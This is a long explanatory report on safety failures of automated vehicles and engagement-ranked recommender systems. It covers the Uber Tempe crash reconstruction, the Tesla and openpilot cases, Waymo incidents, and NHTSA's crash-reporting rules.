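# Safety failures of automated vehicles and recommender systems in use, and how they are assessed and reported

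## How automated driving and recommender systems work, and what counts as a safety failure

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees on a service such as YouTube, TikTok or Facebook. People encounter both kinds of artificial intelligence in daily life, and both have harmed people during ordinary use.

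In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, the legal process by which manufacturers declare and fix safety defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which also covers their recommender systems.

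### One pass through the driving loop

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions. It repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, collect data about the surroundings. Software turns the data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a red light. It estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds, plans a path and speed that keep clear of them, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. An error in one step carries into later steps. If the software classifies a child as a traffic cone, it will predict that the child stays put and plan the path and speed accordingly.

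When a driverless vehicle's software cannot interpret a scene well enough to continue, the vehicle can send a request to a person elsewhere, who replies with information or advice. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard whose vocabulary NHTSA and the NTSB both use, calls this remote assistance. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers or brakes in real time. In one of the standard's examples of remote assistance, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

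The NTSB is investigating a case in which a remote assistant gave a driverless car the wrong answer. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident, which happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached an oncoming school bus that had stopped for pupils with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

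In the Austin case, the car stopped correctly, then moved again because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. How much such assistants matter is disputed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes them as advisers who do not monitor vehicles continuously and whose advice the driving system can use or reject. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo (2024) had said that the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice, and that it resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the distinction between advising and driving is beside the point, and that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. The Austin case supports his view,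 since an assessment of the software alone would leave out the assistant's wrong answer. Assistants who answer a car's questions also do not directly control it when the vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention, a limit raised in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### Who is driving: the SAE levels

Only some cars with driving automation have an automated driving system (ADS). SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by what the system does and what a person must still do.

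| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback if the system cannot continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person who must take over on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
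| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The distinction between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most when assessing a crash. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed together, but it recognises only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver must notice and respond to the rest, so NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requires a Level 2 driver to stay "fully and continuously engaged". At Level 4 the person in the car is a passenger, who may sleep. If something breaks, the system must bring the vehicle to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, for instance on the hard shoulder. If a Level 2 car hits a parked fire engine, an investigator has to ask whether the driver was watching and whether the design made it easy to stop watching. No one in a Level 4 car is responsible for watching, so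 after the same crash the investigator would examine the system and the company that runs it.

At Level 3, the system does all of the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it, typically with several seconds' notice.

Responsibility in this sense is technical, and a court may divide blame differently. The levels also describe what a manufacturer intended a feature to do. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests can conclusively establish it. A Level 3 user who falls asleep still has the duty to take over, and a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver aboard remains Level 4. A higher level does not mean a safer car. The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 4 while parking itself.

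A level means little without the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker designed the system to work. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their domain is simple. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor the limits of their domain and prevent operation outside them. The standard does not require this at Level 2, so a driver may be able to switch on an assistance feature on a road it was not designed for.

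### One request to a feed

A recommender also runs a cycle, which begins when someone opens an app. X (2026) has published a description of its own, and it shows the steps in order. The system fetches the user's recent activity and the list of accounts that the user follows. It gathers candidate posts from those accounts and, by a search for similarity, from the rest of the platform. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. For each remaining post a machine-learning model then estimates the probability of 15 reactions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a block and a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

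Score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

The recommender system lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, runs a final check for spam, violence and similar problems, and shows the top posts.

The weights make up most of the ranking objective, the quantity the recommender maximises. In an invented case with two posts and two reactions, a like has a weight of 1.

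| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 3 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's baby | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Rumour about a local school | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

With a reply weight of 3, the photo scores 0.20 + (3 × 0.01) = 0.23 and comes first. With a weight of 10, the rumour comes first. The order flips at a weight of 5, where both posts score 0.25. An engineer can therefore change the order by changing one number, even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. Negative weights can reverse this change. If the rumour also has a 0.2% chance of drawing a report, and a report weighs −100, its score at a reply weight of 10 drops from 0.45 to 0.25, below the photo's 0.30.

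Real weights can be more lopsided than these. Twitter, now X, released its formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes it as the first major platform to do so. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes.

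Platforms rank posts by engagement, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, watch time and comments. A company may want satisfied users who are still there in five years, but it has no good way to connect that goal to the choice of one post at one moment. It uses engagement because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains, that data is available immediately and for every post. The platform records each reaction and trains its models on the record, so current behaviour affects later recommendations. The essay estimates that using TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos for a single user.

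A recommender system's record of user behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want. Users pay more attention to items ranked at the top, so the ranking partly produces the behaviour that the system later learns from. Some reactions are also better evidence than others. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes impulsive signals, such as resharing a link without opening it, from deliberate ones, such as answering a survey. A formula that only counts comments treats expressions of delight and disgust alike.

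### Hazard, near miss, incident and harm

Harm is injury or damage to people, property, communities or the environment, or a violation of rights. *Name it to tame it* presents definitions of harm-related events developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and its expert group. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event, or series of events, that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Safety engineers also use the term "near miss" for an event in which luck or a late reaction narrowly prevented harm.

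By these definitions the Austin school bus case is a hazard, because the car endangered children but no harm followed. Calling it a near miss would require evidence that a child was nearly in the car's path, which the NTSB does not mention in its account. The NTSB calls the event an "incident", as transport agencies often do for events without injury. The same word can therefore mean different things in two databases, so anyone adding up their entries has to check the definitions first. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes, has its own criteria.

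The OECD definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. A malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended, such as when a radar sensor fails or a filter lets through posts it should have removed. The word "use" matters because much harm occurs without a malfunction. For example, SAE International does not count a brief lapse in a Level 2 feature as a system failure if a built-in design limit causes it. If the driver is looking at a phone during the lapse, people can die in the car even though all its components met their specifications.

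Recommender systems provide the clearest examples of harm without malfunction. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Video makers responded with sexualised and misleading preview images, and the ranking promoted their videos as designed. Facebook's 2018 switch to a score for "meaningful social interactions" is a better-known example. That year the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues reject that description because a platform's ranking influences what creators make and how people react to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes a middle position, that such effects emerge from users and algorithms together and researchers cannot yet fully separate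 the two. The disagreement matters for remedies because engineers can fix a malfunction by restoring the intended behaviour, but preventing these harms requires changing what the system is designed to do.

### Discrete and diffuse harm

A crash happens at a specific time and place and usually has a victim. Even in Austin, where nobody was hurt, investigators could establish the minute, the lanes, the question and the answer, partly from cameras on the bus. They can reconstruct such an event and ask what would have prevented it.

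Harm from a recommender system seldom involves a single event that investigators can examine. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform has 50 million users and that 10 in every 10,000 develop an eating disorder each year for reasons unrelated to the platform. If a ranking change raises the rate to 11 in 10,000, another 5,000 people develop a disorder that year, bringing the total to 55,000. For any one of them, the chance that the change caused the disorder is about 1 in 11, and a doctor could not tell whether it did, even from the user's history. Detecting the effect requires comparing large groups of users with and without the change, and usually only the platform can do this.

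On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The essay argues that recommenders are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate, and that their power and danger come from this aggregate accuracy.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. When a recommender promotes a self-harm video to a particular teenager, the failure involves a specific item, account and time. Moehring and colleagues list such content as one route to harm, alongside compulsive use, where the total amount of use is harmful even if no single item is objectionable. For vehicles, some safety questions can't be answered by examining a single crash, such as whether a fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers would.

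## Reconstructing why an automated vehicle crashed

An automated vehicle records much more about a crash than an ordinary car does. The factory-fitted modules in an ordinary car may save only 8 to 15 seconds of speed, braking and airbag data around an impact. An ADS also logs each step of its driving cycle, from what the sensors detected to what the car planned to do. Investigators start with that log, then look at the person supervising the car, if there was one, and then at the company that put it on the road.

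### From logs to a timeline

Investigators must first secure the data, which requires someone to know that the crash involved automation. In early 2024, two Fords using partial automation hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and the NTSB investigated both crashes. Ford had data links to its cars but had not designed them to transmit crash data. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

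Investigators also depend on the company for much of the evidence. The fullest public example is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on the death of a woman struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Uber supplied the driving data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators checked Uber's speed data against separate recorders that Volvo had built into the car, and they matched. Such checks matter because a company can omit information, as Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did when it briefed regulators on a crash in 2023.

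Next, investigators put every record on one clock and count backwards from the impact in tenths of a second. To locate the failure, they establish what the sensors detected at each moment, how the software classified the object, what path it predicted and what action it chose. If the radar never registered a pedestrian, engineers need to look at the sensors, but better sensors may not help if the software tracked the pedestrian for five seconds and predicted the wrong path.

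The logs cover only part of what happened. In the Tempe case the NTSB published separate factual reports on the vehicle, the cameras and Uber's operations, and a specialist group wrote the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Investigators also interview the people involved, compare their answers with the records and return to the site. They then reanalyze the crash with one thing changed, such as an attentive driver or a different braking system, to find out which changes would have prevented it.

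### Probable cause and unreasonable risk

Two US federal agencies can examine the same crash to answer different questions. The NTSB identifies the probable cause of that particular crash and the contributing factors, then sends recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat, whether a company, a state or another agency. Federal rules describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and a statute bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages.

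NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation investigates whether a product has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It examines a whole population of vehicles or devices, so it gathers similar crashes and looks for a common weakness. In an inquiry into Avride, a developer of automated vehicles, NHTSA reviewed video of crashes in Dallas and Austin and described the issue as the system's "competence" at changing lanes and at responding to vehicles and objects ahead.

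A defect inquiry begins as a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA can close or upgrade to an engineering analysis. It upgraded its inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. A finding of a defect can lead to a recall. NHTSA considers both how often a fault causes trouble and how serious the trouble is. According to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*, the agency cited "low incident occurrence and low incident severity" when it closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars with a phone app. Tesla had by then issued six software updates. The NTSB could still have named a probable cause for any one of the collisions involving the feature, since its test does not depend on how many others there were.

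### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The road was dry and had street lighting. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, with one Uber employee, the operator, in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car was travelling at about the speed limit of 45 mph.

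The NTSB's timeline, shortened here, shows how the software interpreted Herzberg as she crossed.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
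| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; braking suppressed for one second |
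| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the last second because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

The sensors reported no faults, and the radar detected her when she was about 350 feet away. The problem was how Uber's software predicted an object's path. It used the object's past positions and a "goal" that depended on its classification. An object classified as a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new, so someone who had been walking steadily across the road appeared to be standing still.

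Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted the wrong path because of the goal it assigned to the object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane, so it predicted a path beside the car. The software was designed not to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's movement if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

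Uber had also restricted how the car could brake, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for hazards that did not exist. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or for deceleration that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not warn the operator when that second began. If the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, it braked up to its limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without using its strongest permitted braking to soften the impact.

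Rough calculations from the logged speeds show how much each of these choices mattered. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, so removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which is far more survivable. Correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have helped much more than removing the delay, because the car could then have stopped or let her pass.

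Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own ADS was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and there was no rule for which braking command took priority if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are strong evidence but not proof, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was moving at about the pedestrian function's upper speed limit of 43 mph. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also staged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

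### Why people supervise automation poorly

Uber's design made the operator the main protection in an emergency, but a camera inside the car showed that she often looked down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She was looking there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it.

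She told investigators she had been using the tablet Uber had installed for logging events. The tablet's data showed no interaction, and records from a video service showed a television programme streaming to her account throughout the trip.

It was harder to establish whether an attentive driver could have avoided Herzberg. She becomes visible in the dashcam footage only about 2 seconds before impact, but the camera recorded the scene as darker than it was. Four nights later, police returned at the same hour with a similarly dressed officer holding a bicycle, and a colleague driving the Volvo could see the officer from 637 feet. The colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance overstates how far away a normal driver would have noticed her. The NTSB also took into account the car's measured braking and the bend before the crash site, where drivers tend to watch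 their own lane. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to avoid her.

The operator deliberately watched a programme on duty, which broke Uber's rules. The NTSB nevertheless treated her inattention as a typical case of automation complacency, in which people who oversee an automated system gradually stop checking it. Researchers have found the same decline in simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and the NTSB has found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency gets worse as systems become more reliable, because people who rarely have to correct a system have less reason to keep watching it. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

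When a vehicle's design uses a human as a backup, each improvement in the software makes failures rarer but also makes the supervisor less likely to catch the ones that remain. The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two Tesla crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. A company that relies on supervision therefore has to keep the supervisor attentive, and investigators have to examine how it tried to do so.

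Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, Uber moved the logging to a tablet and removed the second person, which let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including Cruise, used two people. Uber's remaining operator no longer had a colleague who could spot hazards and whose presence discouraged phone use, and logging events on the tablet gave the operator another reason to look away from the road.

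Uber could have used video from inside the cars to catch operators using their phones, but supervisors seldom reviewed it, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators in these reviews who had broken the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because supervisors found this many with so few checks, Uber should have suspected that phone use was more widespread. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator, and she had earned a performance reward a few months before the crash.

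The wider organisation had the same weaknesses. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The unit trained operators to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators they routinely saw this happen. But the software they supervised did not treat crossing there as a pedestrian's likely goal. A safety manager who compared the training with the software might have noticed the mismatch.

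The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

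That order is open to question. The NTSB's report describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and finding a foreseeable lapse by one employee is a weak reason to stop looking for a cause. The NTSB's recommendations went beyond that employee. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system and Arizona to require applications for testing, which experts would review. It asked NHTSA to evaluate developers' safety self-assessments and to make submitting them mandatory instead of voluntary. The NTSB could not enforce these recommendations. In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied the following March.

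Uber changed much of the system before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and two people rode in each car. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Engineers can fix software for a scenario they already know, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other hazards.

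### When the driver shares the blame

The Tempe operator was an employee whom Uber had trained and could film. Owners of cars with Level 2 driver assistance supervise similar technology without an employer to train or film them. After a crash, a jury may have to divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer.

That happened after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The figures and the appeal come from an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

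In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely responsible. He was reaching for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. McGee's behaviour was dangerous, but a manufacturer of driver assistance should expect such behaviour.

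In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Most of that total is punitive and doesn't depend on how the jury divided the fault.

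Tesla appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the $200 million punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. Using Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would reduce the punitive award to about $129 million, but using the full compensation would leave it unchanged, because three times that amount is $387 million.

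Tesla built both the car and Autopilot. Responsibility is harder to trace when a car and its driver-assistance software come from different companies, as in NHTSA's inquiry into comma.ai. The company sells a windscreen-mounted device that plugs into existing cars and runs openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 30,000 devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA's early review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

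NHTSA confirmed that openpilot was "on or engaged" in multiple crashes, which leaves open whether it was controlling the car, since a device can be on without being in control. Even when openpilot is in control, it may not be doing the braking. In some models it steers while the car's original cruise control manages speed, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界"安卓"的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade magazine 汽车商业评论. A failure to slow might therefore come from openpilot in one crash and from the car manufacturer's software in another.

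The software may not be comma.ai's own version either, because anyone can modify openpilot and install the result, known as a fork. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 using a fork called FrogPilot hit an empty police car in Louisiana, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. The police car was parked in the left lane with its warning lights on, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). Investigators will need to compare the fork with the official code to see whether any weakness was already in comma.ai's version or was introduced by whoever modified it. Some forks bypass safety limits in the official version, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026).

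comma.ai can point to its warnings. It tells drivers to stay ready to take over, and a camera in the device checks whether they seem distracted or tired. As IT之家 notes, the company also discloses that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair openpilot's performance and that the software deliberately limits how hard it brakes. Earlier federal inquiries concerned similar crashes, including the Autopilot investigation that ended in a Tesla recall.

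However, Lambert reports that NHTSA quoted comma.ai's own advertising to the company, including the promise of software that "[c]an drive for hours without intervention". People stop paying attention when they go hours without intervening. According to 快科技, drivers can also use openpilot on any road, at set speeds of up to 90 mph, although it does not recognise traffic lights or stop signs. NHTSA has to judge the risk. A warning shifts some responsibility to the driver, but it does much less to reduce that risk if the company can predict that many drivers will stop watching.

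### Was the car cautious enough?

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child had run toward the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation five days after the crash.

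The software in the Tempe crash had more than five seconds to respond to someone crossing an open road, but the child in Santa Monica emerged from behind an obstruction, so a lot depended on how the car had approached the scene. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The agency said it would examine how Waymo intends its system to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it keeps to speed limits. It will also examine what the car did after the impact.

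Waymo defended the car by comparing it with a human driver. It said the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the car reacted faster than a good driver could have, and the child was probably hurt less as a result.

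The objection is that "same situation" puts the human at the same place and speed as the car, which leaves out the choice NHTSA is asking about, how fast to approach. A careful driver who sees children and double-parked cars outside a school may already have slowed to, say, 10 mph, which is below the 14 mph impact speed given for the human in the comparison. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so small differences matter. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop one travelling at just under 16 mph in the same distance (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). On Waymo's own figures, approaching slightly more slowly might have avoided the collision.

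Waymo's comparison covers only the reaction once a hazard appears. Many human drivers pass schools faster than 17 mph, and many are not fully attentive, so the car may well have done better than a typical driver. But a typical driver is a lenient standard for a street full of children, and NHTSA's wording suggests a stricter one. To apply it, investigators would need to start the timeline well before the child appeared and find out what speed the software set on that street, whether it recognised the school and the drop-off, and whether it slowed for the double-parked cars that could hide a child.

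## Reporting a crash to the authorities

Before 2021, NHTSA had no reliable way to find out quickly whether a crash involved driving automation. Under an older rule, described in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers reported deaths once a quarter, and only if someone had made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports did not identify which vehicles had automation. NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 to get faster and more specific reports. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. By May 2026 it covered 106 named manufacturers and operators.

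### Which crashes companies must report

For each crash, a company answers up to four questions.

1. Did the crash happen on a public road in the United States? A crash is a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle need not touch anything if its driving contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision.
2. Was an ADS or Level 2 system engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended? An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if it failed.
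3. Did anyone die or go to hospital for treatment, did an air bag deploy in any vehicle, or did any vehicle strike a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user? For an ADS only, did any vehicle need towing? One "yes" means that a report is due within five calendar days.
4. If an ADS crash caused only lesser property damage, will the damage probably exceed $1,000, was the company's vehicle the only one involved, or did it strike another vehicle or object? One "yes" means that a report is due by the 15th of the following month.

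A company does not have to report a Level 2 crash that meets none of the conditions in the third question. Both deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

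If a van rolls into the back of a driverless taxi at a red light and causes $600 of damage, the taxi company does not have to report the crash, because the damage is below $1,000 and the taxi did not strike anything. If the bumper contains a sensor that raises the damage to $2,500, the company must file a monthly report.

In the second crash, a driver switches off a Level 2 system on a motorway and hits a barrier 12 seconds later. A truck tows the car away, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. The system was engaged within the 30-second window, but the manufacturer does not have to report the crash, because towing makes a crash reportable only if the car was using an ADS. If it had been, the company would have had five days to report.

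In the third, a driverless taxi brakes hard for a plastic bag. The driver behind swerves and knocks over a cyclist, who is bruised but goes home. The company must report the crash even though the taxi touched nobody, because its braking contributed to a collision in which another vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. If the company learns of the crash from a news story on 3 March, its report is due by 8 March. No report would be due if the swerving car had narrowly missed the cyclist.

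### What changed in 2025

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required companies to report a crash within one day if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. They had to update the report within ten days. They also had to report every ADS crash, however minor, and file a form each month even when they had nothing to report. If a carmaker and a software developer both knew of a crash, both had to report it.

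The one-day deadline required companies to keep staff on call at weekends and on holidays, and companies had argued that the haste made errors more likely. NHTSA often took several days to follow up, and most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. NHTSA therefore probably lost little in most cases by moving to a five-day deadline.

Dropping some Level 2 reports is harder to defend. Manufacturers previously had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing, so they would have had to report the motorway crash above. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised this change, arguing that NHTSA should have dealt with companies' underreporting instead of narrowing the rules. The narrower rules also make reports harder to compare over time, because a fall after June 2025 may mean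 only that fewer crashes qualified.

### The 2026 renewal

A US agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public. NHTSA's three-year approval for the Standing General Order dated from March 2023, so in March 2026 the agency asked for comments on renewing it. It estimated that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319 under the earlier version. NHTSA allowed two hours for each of about 9,570 initial reports and updates, and estimated the total labour cost at about $2.4 million.

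The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, replied that this figure leaves out much of the work. Manufacturers must check every crash they hear about to decide whether they have to report it. Between 2018 and 2022 they received an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year under NHTSA's older reporting rules, although many did not involve driver assistance. If each check took half an hour, the checks would add 9,000 hours to the estimate. The alliance's objection to the method is reasonable, but even twice NHTSA's estimated cost would come to about 30 cents for each new vehicle sold in a year.

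The alliance also wanted NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports, which make up about 40% of the initial reports NHTSA expects. It argued that NHTSA could rely on the older reports and on complaints from owners. But the older reports do not identify vehicles with Level 2 systems, and owners may not know whether a system was engaged. NHTSA rejected the proposal in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), noting that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

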